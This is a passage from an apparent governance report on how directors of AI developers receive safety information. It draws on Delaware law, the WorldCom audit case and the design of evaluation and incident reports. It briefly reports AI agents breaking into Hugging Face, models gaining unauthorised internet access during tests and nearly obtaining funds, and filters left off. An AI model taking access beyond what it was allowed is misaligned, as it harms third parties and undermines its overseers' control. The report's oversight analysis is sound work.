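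Automatic reporting makes the company responsible for informing directors. A rule might require management to send them every result above a danger threshold within five days, whether or not anyone had asked. The rule would have to specify which results count, or managers would again decide what the board needs to know. Automatic reporting and inspection rights work best together, because a director can learn from a report that something happened and then use her right to inspect to check the details.

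### People outside the right

Only directors can use section 220(d) to demand a company's records. Zico Kolter attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as an observer, so he cannot use it and can see only what his arrangement with the company entitles him to see. A director who resigns in protest also loses this right, just when she may most want documents to support her account.

The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board are not directors, but their trust holds a special class of stock, so it might be able to use the stockholders' right to inspect company records. That would give it minutes and board papers, so the trustees would mostly learn what the board had already learned. They would have little chance of getting raw evaluation logs, because a stockholder seeking other specific records now has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records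 are essential to a proper purpose.

The trustees might have a better argument based on *Kalisman*. Laster noted that a stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as a director it placed on the board, if everyone understands that the director acts as its representative. This probably doesn't describe the trust's appointees, since a director the trust chooses does not necessarily act on its behalf. An express agreement giving trustees access would be much more dependable.

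Section 220(d) refers to "the corporation's" records, and the provision on subsidiaries appears only in the part about stockholders. A director of a parent company such as Alphabet could therefore inspect evaluation results held by the parent, but would have a weaker claim to results held only by a subsidiary. At OpenAI, most of the foundation's directors avoid this problem because they also sit on the group's board. For the others, the practical solution is for the foundation to use its control of the group to obtain the records.

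### The duty to have a reporting system

Delaware's courts also expect boards to receive some information without having to ask for it. This duty comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to settle claims arising from illegal payments to doctors. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice the payments. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement because he thought the claims were weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has an information and reporting system they consider adequate.

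Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and held that directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it. Both require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job and weren't merely careless. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Its directors won because they had a reasonable reporting system, even though it failed.

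The court treated the duty as part of directors' duty of loyalty. Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so a director who loses a *Caremark* case may have to pay personally. Insurance often covers a settlement, however.

For more than two decades, these cases nearly always failed. Then, in 2015, listeria in Blue Bell Creameries ice cream killed three people. A stockholder used section 220 to get the company's records and found very little about food safety in the board's minutes. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed his lawsuit to continue. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring management to report on it. Managers had received alarming test results, but the minutes did not show that they had told the directors.

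Blue Bell argued that it had to follow food regulations and that managers reported to the board on operations. The court did not accept this as a substitute for a board-level system. Because Blue Bell made only ice cream, food safety was "mission critical", and directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In *In re Boeing* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found that the complaint adequately alleged both kinds of breach by the directors, failing to set up a system for monitoring safety and ignoring a warning sign. According to the complaint, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, the board didn't discuss it regularly, management reported on it only when it chose to, and employees had no established way to bring safety complaints to the board. The directors allegedly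 treated the first crash as a public relations problem and did not investigate whether the aircraft was safe.

Both decisions used gaps in the board's records as evidence. If safety reports reach a board regularly, its minutes and meeting papers should mention them. When they don't, a court can infer that the board had no system for monitoring safety. The 2025 amendments seem likely to make this record even more important, because a stockholder will now find it harder to get emails that might contradict it.

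Neither decision followed a trial. The judges had to assume that the stockholders' allegations were true, and decided only whether the cases could continue. Boeing's directors later settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

### Officers must report upward

*In re McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers. Stockholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. The court held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own areas and deal with warning signs or report them upward. It later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded once they knew about the problem.

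An AI developer's head of safety may therefore have a legal duty to pass on serious warnings, if the job makes them an officer. An ordinary safety researcher would not usually have this duty. The head of safety could comply by telling the chief executive, without any director finding out. The chief executive would then have to decide whether to tell the board, subject to the same bad-faith standard.

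The duty would have done little about the delay in the Hugging Face case, since an officer who hasn't recognised a warning sign can't knowingly conceal it.

### Would model safety be "mission critical"?

The argument from *Marchand* is easy to make for OpenAI or Anthropic. Their businesses depend on a small family of models, as Blue Bell's depended on ice cream, and a dangerous failure could injure the public and ruin the company. Both companies also say that safety is central to their purpose, so a director would have trouble convincing a judge that safety had seemed a minor operational matter.

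The counterargument is that *Caremark* mainly concerns lawbreaking, while many AI risks are business risks that the law leaves companies free to take. Corporate law scholar Stephen Bainbridge's *Don't Compound the Caremark Mistake by Extending it to ESG Oversight* (2022) opposed extending the duty broadly to environmental and social risks. Courts have also been cautious. After hackers compromised software made by SolarWinds, stockholders alleged that its board had gone more than two years without a report on cybersecurity. In 2022, Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical to such a company, but dismissed the case. The directors had assigned the subject to committees, and he found poor oversight but no bad faith. He also observed that successful cases had typically involved violations of law.

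California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has narrowed this gap since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain critical incidents to the state, so at least part of model safety is now a matter of legal compliance. A court would therefore probably accept that model safety is mission critical at a company whose main business is frontier models. That is less clear for Alphabet or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising.

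A plaintiff would still have to prove bad faith, and most such cases fail on that point. OpenAI and Anthropic both have board safety committees, which makes it very hard to argue that their directors set up no monitoring system at all. The duty also leaves the system's design largely to the board. A quarterly briefing from management might satisfy it, even if the briefing left out the results that most worried the safety team.

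A plaintiff could instead argue that directors ignored warnings, but would have to show that the warnings reached them. If OpenAI's executives never passed on the two employees' emails about missing monitors, those emails are weak evidence that the directors acted in bad faith. The directors' response to the Hugging Face attack would be easier to challenge, because by late July 2026 the company was publicly saying that it was briefing the committee.

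## The audit committee as a model

Delaware law leaves boards largely free to decide how they learn about most risks, but federal law sets out much of the system for financial reporting. Nearly every company with shares on a US stock exchange must have an audit committee of independent directors, and the outside auditor works for that committee rather than the chief executive. Congress made this compulsory in 2002, after a series of accounting frauds. An internal auditor at WorldCom, a telecommunications company, exposed the fraud there by bypassing her boss and going to a director.

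### WorldCom

WorldCom's biggest expense was line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data. In 2001 its chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, directed finance staff to start moving some of these costs into capital asset accounts. An expense reduces profit immediately, whereas a company spreads the cost of an asset over several years, so the change made WorldCom look much more profitable than it was. In *Report of Investigation*, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) counted more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries of various kinds between 1999 and 2002. All three were new to WorldCom's board when they began investigating.

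WorldCom already had an audit committee of four independent directors. It met three to five times a year, usually for about an hour. Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor, gave the committee a report on 2001 that marked the company's processes green throughout. Andersen had privately classed WorldCom as a "maximum risk" client, and management had refused Andersen access to the general ledger, the central record of the company's transactions. Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that Andersen told the committee either fact.

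Several people in the finance and accounting departments knew or suspected that the accounts were wrong. Some complained to their supervisors, but apparently none went to internal audit before April 2002. Some employees thought, mostly correctly, that internal audit reported to Sullivan, which made it a poor place to report him. One believed he would risk his job by raising his concerns there.

The internal audit team, run by Cynthia Cooper, found the entries anyway. In late May 2002 the team brought forward a review of capital spending. On 29 May a colleague attributed part of a discrepancy to "prepaid capacity" of about $800 million a quarter, which he said he didn't understand. Gene Morse, a manager on the team, searched the computerised journal and soon found the entries because they were very large and in round numbers.

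Cooper discussed the review with Sullivan on 11 June. He asked her to delay it until the third quarter because management had some things to "clean up" first. She carried on, although he was her boss for most purposes. The next day she and her colleague Glyn Smith contacted Max Bobbitt, the audit committee's chair, according to WorldCom's *Revised Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act* (2002).

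Bobbitt supported her but did not immediately tell the whole committee. On 13 June Cooper met him and Farrell Malone of KPMG, the firm that had replaced Andersen a month earlier. She thought the committee should hear what she had found so far. The two men thought it was too early to raise the matter at the committee's meeting the next day, because her audit was only half done. On 14 June Sullivan told the full board that the second-quarter accounts would be complicated and include large write-downs. He later admitted that he had planned to write down the capital accounts in that quarter, which might have hidden the entries permanently.

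On 17 June the controller, David Myers, told Cooper that he had no support for the entries and would not create any. Two days later Bobbitt briefed a second committee member, Judith Areen, and they called the committee's own law firm. On 20 June Sullivan asked Bobbitt to wait until the end of the week before informing the committee. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that day. On 25 June, thirteen days after Cooper first contacted Bobbitt, the board dismissed Sullivan and WorldCom announced that it had misstated $3.852 billion of costs. The company filed for bankruptcy within a month.

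This strongly supports a channel that bypasses management, since the executive who twice asked for delay had also ordered the entries. It is weaker evidence for any particular structure, because Cooper reached Bobbitt under the old one. The committee could already meet the auditors without management, but for three years nobody had used those meetings to tell it about the fraud. Beresford and colleagues blamed Cooper's reporting line to Sullivan, but they also found that her department had left financial questions to Andersen until early 2002. The committee had little say in her priorities. Her department was also short of staff, with one auditor per 3,111 employees, compared with one per 1,639 at other telecommunications companies.

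### Section 301 and Rule 10A-3

President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002, five weeks after WorldCom's announcement. Section 301 directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write rules on audit committees, as Mondaq's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Listing Standards for Audit Committees* explains. In 2003 the SEC adopted Rule 10A-3, which bars exchanges from listing a company unless its audit committee meets certain requirements. eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees* gives the current text.

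Every member of the audit committee must be an independent director. Members can't take consulting, advisory or similar fees from the company apart from their pay for board work, and the ban covers fees that go to a member's spouse or law firm. They also can't be affiliates of the company, a category that includes its executives. A board safety committee that copied this rule would have to exclude an academic whom the developer pays as a research consultant, even if she understood the models better than anyone else on the board.

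The audit committee must itself appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor, who reports directly to it. The committee also settles disagreements between the auditor and management over the accounts. WorldCom's committee had only recommended an auditor to the full board. The committee's control over the auditor is probably the most important part of the rule, because an auditor who depends on the finance chief for next year's contract has a reason to accept the finance chief's explanations.

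The audit committee must set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. WorldCom's written policy had directed employees to their managers, human resources or the legal department, and the company had no system that encouraged them to contact outside directors. The rule covers only accounting and auditing, so a company could comply fully without giving a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous any way to reach a director.

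**Advisers and funding.** The committee can hire its own lawyers and other experts whenever it decides it needs them. The company must pay for them, along with the auditor and the committee's ordinary expenses, and the committee decides how much is appropriate. Without the funding requirement, a finance chief could stop the committee from hiring advisers by refusing to pay them.

Rule 10A-3 applies to Alphabet and Meta but not to privately held developers. It will apply to Anthropic if its planned share sale goes ahead, and the company would then have up to a year to make every member of its audit committee independent. The rule would govern how Anthropic's directors learn about its revenue, but it would not require anyone to show them an evaluation.

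### What auditors must report

Controlling the auditor is of limited use if the auditor keeps quiet, as Andersen did. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Sarbanes-Oxley created to regulate auditors, sets out what they must tell the committee in *AS 1301*. The auditor must report any disagreement with management that could be significant to the accounts, even if the two sides have since resolved it. The auditor must also give the committee the list of errors that management left uncorrected, and disclose any non-trivial errors that management corrected but the company might not have found without the audit.

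The auditor must also report obstruction, including when management delays, withholds information, makes staff unavailable or leaves too little time for the audit. Andersen's trouble with WorldCom's general ledger is a clear example, and Beresford and colleagues thought the company's audit committee had been entitled to hear about it even under the rules of the time.

Management, rather than the auditor, may present some matters to the committee, such as accounting policies and unusual transactions. The auditor must then take part in the discussion, confirm that management has covered the matters adequately and supply anything missing. All of this has to happen before the auditor issues its report, although in urgent cases the auditor can tell the chair first. PCAOB's *Audit Focus* reports that the regulator's staff still find a large number of deficiencies in what auditors tell committees.

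Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which dates from 1995, can take a problem beyond the board. Every audit must include procedures for detecting illegal acts that would affect the accounts, according to U.S. Code's *Audit requirements*. When an auditor concludes that an illegal act has probably occurred, the escalation works like this:

1. The auditor tells management and makes sure that the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
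2. If the act is material and the company fails to deal with it, the auditor considers whether that failure would justify a non-standard audit report or resignation. If so, it reports directly to the full board.
3. The company must notify the SEC within one business day and give the auditor a copy of the notice, as OpenJurist's *15 USC 78j1* sets out.
4. If the company doesn't notify the SEC, the auditor must send the SEC its own report within another business day.

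PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities* notes that such reports are rare. Companies may fix problems before the auditor has to go that far, or auditors may avoid reaching the conclusion that would oblige them to report a client. The number of reports alone can't show which explanation is right. At WorldCom, Andersen apparently never reached the first step, because it did not know about the transferred line costs.

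### The internal auditor's double line

An outside auditor belongs to a separate firm, so it can answer to the committee alone, but an internal auditor is an employee who needs a budget, an office and cooperation from other departments. Companies therefore usually give the head of internal audit two reporting lines. The functional line runs to the board or audit committee and covers what internal audit examines, what it finds and whether it has enough resources. The administrative line usually runs to the chief executive and covers matters such as expenses and personnel procedures.

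The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, publishes the standards for this arrangement. The previous edition called it a "dual-reporting relationship" (*Standards Update Mapping new to old*). The current edition, *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), took effect on 9 January 2025 (RiskCompliance.biz, *The IIA Celebrates the Effective Date of the Global Internal Audit Standards*, 2025). Under these standards, internal audit's authority comes from its direct reporting line to the board. The board approves internal audit's charter, plan and budget, asks whether anyone is restricting its work, and regularly meets the head of internal audit without senior management. If the head leaves, the board appoints the temporary replacement.

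The standards still give management a substantial role. Executives comment on internal audit's remit, and the head of internal audit must coordinate with them on communications to the board. The accompanying guidance recommends that the charter describe how the company reviews the head's performance. This deserves directors' attention because a chief executive who writes the annual review can put pressure on an auditor whose findings go to the board. The standards are professional rules rather than law. A board and its management can agree to drop one of the conditions as unnecessary if the head of audit accepts this and records the reasons.

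Cooper had something like a double reporting line at WorldCom, but her functional line to the audit committee was weak. Her staff attended every committee meeting, and the committee had to agree to her appointment or dismissal. It did not set her priorities or follow up on the problems she found. Her administrative boss, Sullivan, was the person she ended up investigating. Reporting to the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, would have avoided that conflict, although Sullivan claimed that Ebbers had also known about the entries.

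### Banks, security and privacy

Regulators have applied parts of this arrangement to risks that have little to do with accounting. Examples are the Federal Reserve's rule on chief risk officers at large banks (12 CFR 252.33), New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies (23 NYCRR 500) and Article 38 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

| Officer | Reports to | How often | Protection |
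|---|---|---|---|
| Bank chief risk officer | The board's risk committee and the chief executive | At least quarterly | Pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk |
| New York chief information security officer | The board or equivalent body, in writing | At least yearly | None specified |
| EU data protection officer | The "highest management level" | Not specified | Company can't give instructions on the officer's tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them |

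The bank rule comes closest to the internal auditor's dual reporting line. New York's rule guarantees a report to the board but does not specify who can dismiss the officer who writes it. The European officer has the strongest personal protection but reports to the highest management level, which may consist of the executives whose plans the officer has criticised. A combination of the European officer's protection and the bank officer's access to a committee would serve a head of safety at an AI developer better than any one of these rules.

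In September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out a similar arrangement for AI. Each company is to monitor its models with internal controls and have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees both sets of reports. The National Law Review notes that the accord is voluntary and doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious problem. The accord also has "the company" choose the outside evaluator, so management could make the choice, which Rule 10A-3 doesn't allow for a company's financial auditor.

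### What safety auditing lacks

When Malone objected to WorldCom's entries, he could appeal to generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard for American company accounts. Sullivan's explanation seemed reasonable to some non-accountants at the committee's meeting, but KPMG and Andersen both rejected it within four days. Andersen's representatives did so after only hearing Sullivan's memo read to them.

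AI safety has no equivalent of generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Schuett contrasts a financial audit, in which a certified firm checks accounts against a recognised standard, with a model audit, in which an organisation such as METR might test a model on a list of tasks. Those tests may show that the model can help with a cyberattack, but not whether the company's safeguards are good enough to release it. If the head of safety thinks they aren't and the chief executive thinks they are, directors can't ask a second firm and expect a quick, definite answer.

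Developers can close part of this gap now. A published safety framework contains criteria, so an auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. California already requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Auditing whether a framework is strict enough is much harder, and a company that writes its own criteria may make them easy to meet. Accounting also involves more judgment than this comparison suggests. Under AS 1301, for example, auditors must report possible bias in management's estimates even when each estimate is individually reasonable.

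Safety evaluators also have no licensing system. Financial auditors must register with the PCAOB, which inspects and can discipline them. METR has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, but Schuett notes that it considers itself a research organisation, not an auditor. The accord sets no qualifications, independence standards or test methods for evaluators. Congress could create a licensing body, as it did for accountants in 2002, but accounting was already a large profession by then. A regulator of AI evaluators would start with a handful of organisations, several of which depend on developers for access to their models. A licence wouldn't guarantee good work either, since Andersen was licensed and one of the world's five biggest accounting firms when it approved Enron's misleading accounts.

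Companies publish accounts every quarter, so the audit committee knows when to meet and the auditor has a definite document to examine. Developers could also write a safety statement every quarter, and add one before each major release. However, accounts mainly describe the past, and a company can correct them later. A safety assessment is partly a forecast, and if it is wrong, the harm may be irreversible. The thirteen days from Cooper's first approach to a public correction were fast for a company's accounts, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in three days.

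The legal consequences are also very different. A judge sentenced Ebbers to 25 years in prison and Sullivan to five. Investors can sue a company and its auditor over false accounts. An executive who gives directors an overly favourable summary of a biological weapons test faces much less personal risk, unless the same claim also misleads investors or a regulator. Legislation could change that. The accord has no penalties, but it suggests that lawmakers might eventually turn its commitments into law.

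### Parts that work without an accounting standard

Most of Rule 10A-3 has little to do with accounting, so a safety committee can also exclude executives and paid consultants, hire its own experts, control its own budget and accept anonymous complaints. A board can adopt all of these provisions by resolution, even before people agree on what makes a model safe.

The duty to report obstruction would be especially useful because a director needs no technical training to understand that management withheld the test logs, gave evaluators two days instead of ten, or overruled the head of safety. The rule for management's presentations could also transfer almost unchanged. If an executive presents the evaluation results, the head of safety could attend to confirm that the account is fair, with a duty to mention anything missing.

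Control over the outside evaluator would transfer less completely. A committee can choose the evaluator and pay its fees, but the evaluator still needs engineers to provide model checkpoints and explain the monitoring systems. Management could therefore obstruct an evaluator it had no power to dismiss. The committee would have to insist on the evaluator's access as well as its independence, which would take time. Beresford and colleagues thought WorldCom's audit committee members needed much more than their three to five hours a year to understand the company.

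The auditor's overall verdict is the part of financial auditing least suited to safety. When an auditor approves a set of accounts, readers know which standard the accounts are supposed to meet. Without such a standard, a statement that an AI model is safe could reassure directors more than it should. WorldCom's audit committee took great comfort from a report that was entirely green. A list of findings and disagreements would serve directors better. Section 10A's route to a regulator would also need changes, because it is triggered by an illegal act. It could work if a developer violated California law by breaking its own framework, but an auditor would have nothing to report if a model was dangerous but legal.

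## Which safety documents a board would receive

To oversee the safety of a frontier model, a board would need capability evaluation results, incident reports and the safety team's risk assessments. All three can be long and technical, so someone has to shorten them for directors, and what that person leaves out can greatly affect how well the board oversees safety.

### Capability evaluation results

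A full evaluation report identifies the model version, the task and what counts as a pass. It records how many attempts the model made, which tools it had and whether its safeguards were on. It also gives the threshold for concern and any reasons to distrust the score, such as signs that the model recognised the test.

Testers also need to record how hard they tried to get a good performance out of the model, a process called elicitation. Techniques include chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the testers keep the best. In an October 2024 entry in its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques like these. A score alone would not have revealed this gap, but Anthropic disclosed it in its internal report. The company thought it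 unlikely that the tests had badly understated the model's abilities.

Summaries tend to give a test's score without the conditions under which it was obtained. Even a director who doesn't follow the biology can ask for the highest score under any conditions, how close it came to the threshold, and what the testers would have tried with another week. She should also check the test's date. Gomez and colleagues rate model tests as the kind of assurance that goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding better prompts and new jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's refusals.

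### Incident reports

A full incident report needs a timeline showing when the event began, when someone noticed it, and when senior people heard about it. It should also cover the cause, the harm, what the model could access, any earlier warnings, who has to fix the problem, and the deadline for fixing it.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. The office of US Representative Casar then sent a follow-up letter listing questions that the company had not fully answered. The office asked which models and dates Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs covered, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and what the task prompts and the models' written reasoning contained. It also asked how close one model had come to obtaining funds, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no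 other incidents. Directors could use these questions as a checklist, because they don't need technical training to notice a missing answer.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, there was a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed third-party systems in January. The company didn't discover it until August. The model had access because a misconfiguration connected the tests to the internet. A short summary would probably mention the misconfiguration but leave out the seven-month delay and how widely investigators had searched. The delay and the scope of the search would better help a director judge how many other incidents the company might have missed.

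### Safety assessments

The closest public equivalent to a safety assessment is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), first published in February. It covers all of Anthropic's models, including those used only internally, along with the company's safeguards and its overall judgement of risk. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model, which mainly describes what that model can do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each Risk Report to set out the dangers considered, the evidence about each model, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. It must also cover noteworthy departures from the safety practices described in the previous report.

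February's report is more than 100 pages long and includes a summary table that rates four dangers. For example, it rates the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons low, "but with substantial uncertainty". These ratings can help a director decide what to read first, but they don't show how strong the evidence is or who disagreed.

Ratings can also draw attention away from more important facts. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that models act on goals their developers didn't intend, from very low to low. Most press coverage led with that change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the most serious disclosure was in a later section. For eleven months, until April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping build biological weapons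 had not run on contractors' chats. In February, during this gap, Anthropic's summary table listed the filters among its protections. The company may not have known about the gap, but a director relying on that table would have had no reason to ask about it.

Public versions of these reports omit some material. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or personal privacy, and to keep dangerous information from the public. The company must disclose that each redaction exists. In February's report, even the title of one appendix is redacted. METR (2026) read the unredacted text of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages missing from the public version, and assessed whether the company's reasons for redacting were sound.

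A board could receive an unredacted safety report and still not see the evidence behind it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's February report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as internal research tests and a staff survey.

### How 31% becomes "below threshold"

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer tests whether a new model can plan a hazardous laboratory procedure. The model succeeds in 18 of 100 attempts with standard prompting and 31 of 100 with stronger prompting. The company's internal threshold is 25%.

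The testers' full report gives 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance in a sample of this size. The intervals are roughly 12% to 27% for standard prompting and 23% to 41% for stronger prompting. According to the report, the team had only two days to improve the prompts. One tester recommends treating the model as over the threshold.

| Summary | What it contains | What this step removed |
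|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation lead's note | 18% with standard prompting, 31% with stronger prompting, and one tester's objection | The ranges, the number of attempts and the two-day limit |
| 2. Head of safety's memo | 18%, "higher with specialised prompting", and "some differences of view" | The 31% result and what the tester recommended |
| 3. Vice-president's launch paper | 18%, against a threshold of 25% | The stronger prompting and any sign of disagreement |
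| 4. Board slide | "Below threshold" | Both remaining numbers |

The slide is accurate if the threshold applies to standard prompting, and the company never wrote down which kind of prompting it meant. But someone trying to misuse the model wouldn't use only standard prompts.

He could also try more than once. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 63%, with standard prompting and 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, with stronger prompting. The practical danger could be lower, because he would still have to recognise which attempt had worked. Directors need to know whether the threshold refers to one attempt or several.

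The result from stronger prompting doesn't prove that the model is over the threshold, since its range extends below 25%. But it is a good reason to run more tests, and the directors could have requested them if they had seen the result. The slide had room for both results (18% with standard prompting and 31% with stronger prompting), the 25% threshold and one tester's objection.

### A missing answer in a real report

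METR (2026) found a milder version of this problem in Anthropic's February report, where the company counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

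Five people initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report then stated that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." One of the five had never directly answered the question. The report also left out the word "modest", which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

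Even a correct count would have been weak evidence, because all 16 employees could have put the chance at 40% and still been counted as thinking it unlikely. METR also worried that contacting only the people who gave alarming answers could bias the results towards low risk, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on outside evidence, including its own tests and several months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It expected Anthropic to correct the count and restore "modest". The case is a useful warning for boards because directors can read a summary with the right conclusion and still misjudge how well the evidence supports it.

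### Raw data, fixed reports and triggers

Giving directors raw data on request can protect them from bad summaries by letting them check claims that seem suspicious. The published report alone would not have revealed the missing survey answer, which METR learned about through correspondence with Anthropic. But a director who sees "below threshold" may not suspect anything, and if she does ask for the data, she could receive thousands of pages of transcripts that she can't interpret.

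A second option is a fixed report with fields that the authors can't delete:

- **Method:** the model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts and time spent on elicitation.
- **Uncertainty:** the range around each result and any reasons the true figure might be higher.
- **Dissent:** objections in the objectors' own words, with the response to each.
- **Unresolved issues:** what remains to be done, who is responsible and the deadline. An item stays on the list until the committee agrees to remove it.

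The response to each objection matters because an author can acknowledge a problem and then ignore it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi (2026) complained that Anthropic had several times conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. People could still fill in the form without thinking carefully, and "no dissent" could become a stock phrase. One safeguard would be to have the testers confirm that entry themselves. For surveys, the form should include people's first answers and their answers after any follow-up.

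The third option is a trigger that sends a result to the board's safety committee immediately. In the invented example, the trigger could be a score above 25% with any prompts the team had tried. The 31% result would then reach directors without going through four summaries. However, a team that knows the threshold might stop improving its prompts once it scores 24%. A trigger also works only for dangers that someone has thought to test for.

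If a board could have only one of these, the fixed report would probably be the best choice, because it gives directors the facts they need to decide what else to request.

### Sorting incidents by urgency

Anthropic's policy already has two speeds for reports that the company has broken its own safety rules. The board receives quarterly updates on all such reports, whether or not investigators confirm them, and prompt notice of any confirmed report that involves a material safety risk. A broader scale for incidents could look like this:

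| When directors hear | Events |
|---|---|
| Immediately: a call to the committee chair within 24 hours and a written note to members within 72 | A model enters an outside system without permission. Someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The company finds that a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons was off. |
| Monthly | A model gets out of its test environment but isn't known to have entered anyone else's system. A less critical safeguard fails. The same minor problem keeps happening. |
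| Quarterly | Totals and trends for minor events, reports that investigators couldn't confirm, and every event that someone moved to a lower level |

Staff should sort an event by the worst harm it could plausibly have caused, and choose the higher level when unsure. The immediate level shouldn't require a completed investigation, since confirming what happened can take weeks. The quarterly list of downgraded events would let directors see whether managers were understating incidents.

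Under this scale, OpenAI's directors would have learned of the agents' unauthorised internet access from a monthly report in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, provided staff had recorded what they saw. A quarterly report could easily have come too late. Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August, so it could not have told its board earlier. Every report should therefore show how long detection took.

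### Keeping the reading manageable

Sending directors more documents can leave them less informed, because long reports take hours to read. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that August's Risk Report is 186 pages long and that a new edition comes out every three to six months. At two minutes a page, the August edition takes more than six hours to read. thezvi found almost all of that edition new, so skipping the familiar parts wouldn't have saved much time.

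Instead of the full report, directors could receive a few pages containing the mandatory fields and a list of changes since the last report, with page references to the full text. One or two committee members would read the full report. The safety team should write the short version, because otherwise the executive who wants to launch the model could decide what counts as important.

### Hazardous details

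Directors rarely need the hazardous details in an evaluation report, such as a procedure the model produced. They need to know that the procedure was workable, under what conditions the model produced it, and who checked it.

Gomez and colleagues note that auditors can give better assurance when they have technical information such as logs and code, but that this access also increases the security risk. Their options for managing it include tiered access, clean rooms and limits on how long auditors have access. A board could use a similar system:

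1. Every director receives the results, methods, dissent and unresolved issues.
2. Safety committee members can read test transcripts in a secure room, on company computers, without taking copies.
3. A technical adviser working for the board checks the most dangerous passages and tells the committee whether they support the report's conclusions.

Management could misuse this system to hide embarrassing material along with dangerous material. Boards could reduce this risk by adopting Anthropic's rule for public reports. Each redaction would be marked and explained, and the adviser could check whether the redacted text changed the conclusion.

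The need for secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a whole report from the board. Anthropic promises to share its final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and a handful of directors would add few readers. Directors may be easier targets for hackers, since they often work elsewhere and use their own devices, but having them read the report in a reading room deals with that risk.

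### Directors with ties to investors or rivals

A capability result can also be worth money. A competitor might learn from it that a training method works, or an investor might learn that a launch will be late. A director who works for an investment fund may have colleagues with stakes in several AI developers and could pass on something useful without meaning to.

Anthropic bars the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. A board couldn't apply that rule to all its members, because directors often own shares and some represent investors. It could require directors to disclose their interests in other developers and recuse themselves from particular items, which means not receiving the papers and leaving the room for the discussion. The other independent directors should decide when this is necessary,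 because a chief executive with that power could use a minor conflict to exclude his strictest critic.

A recused director should still learn the overall risk rating and whether anyone dissented, because he remains partly responsible for the company. In Delaware, a company generally can't choose which directors receive information, so it is safest to agree the terms of recusal before a director joins the board.

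## Safety staff and internal auditors who report to the board

Even a well-designed safety report may leave out bad news if its author could lose her job over it. Her independence depends on who hired her, who sets her pay and who can dismiss her. If the head of safety, or an internal auditor who checks the safety team's work, reported directly to the board, some of that power would move from the chief executive to the directors.

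### Tests of a direct line

On an organisation chart, a solid line usually connects an employee to her main boss, and a dotted line marks a secondary reporting relationship. A company can draw a dotted line from its head of safety to the board's safety committee without changing anything about her job.

| Question | A dotted line may mean | A direct line means |
|---|---|---|
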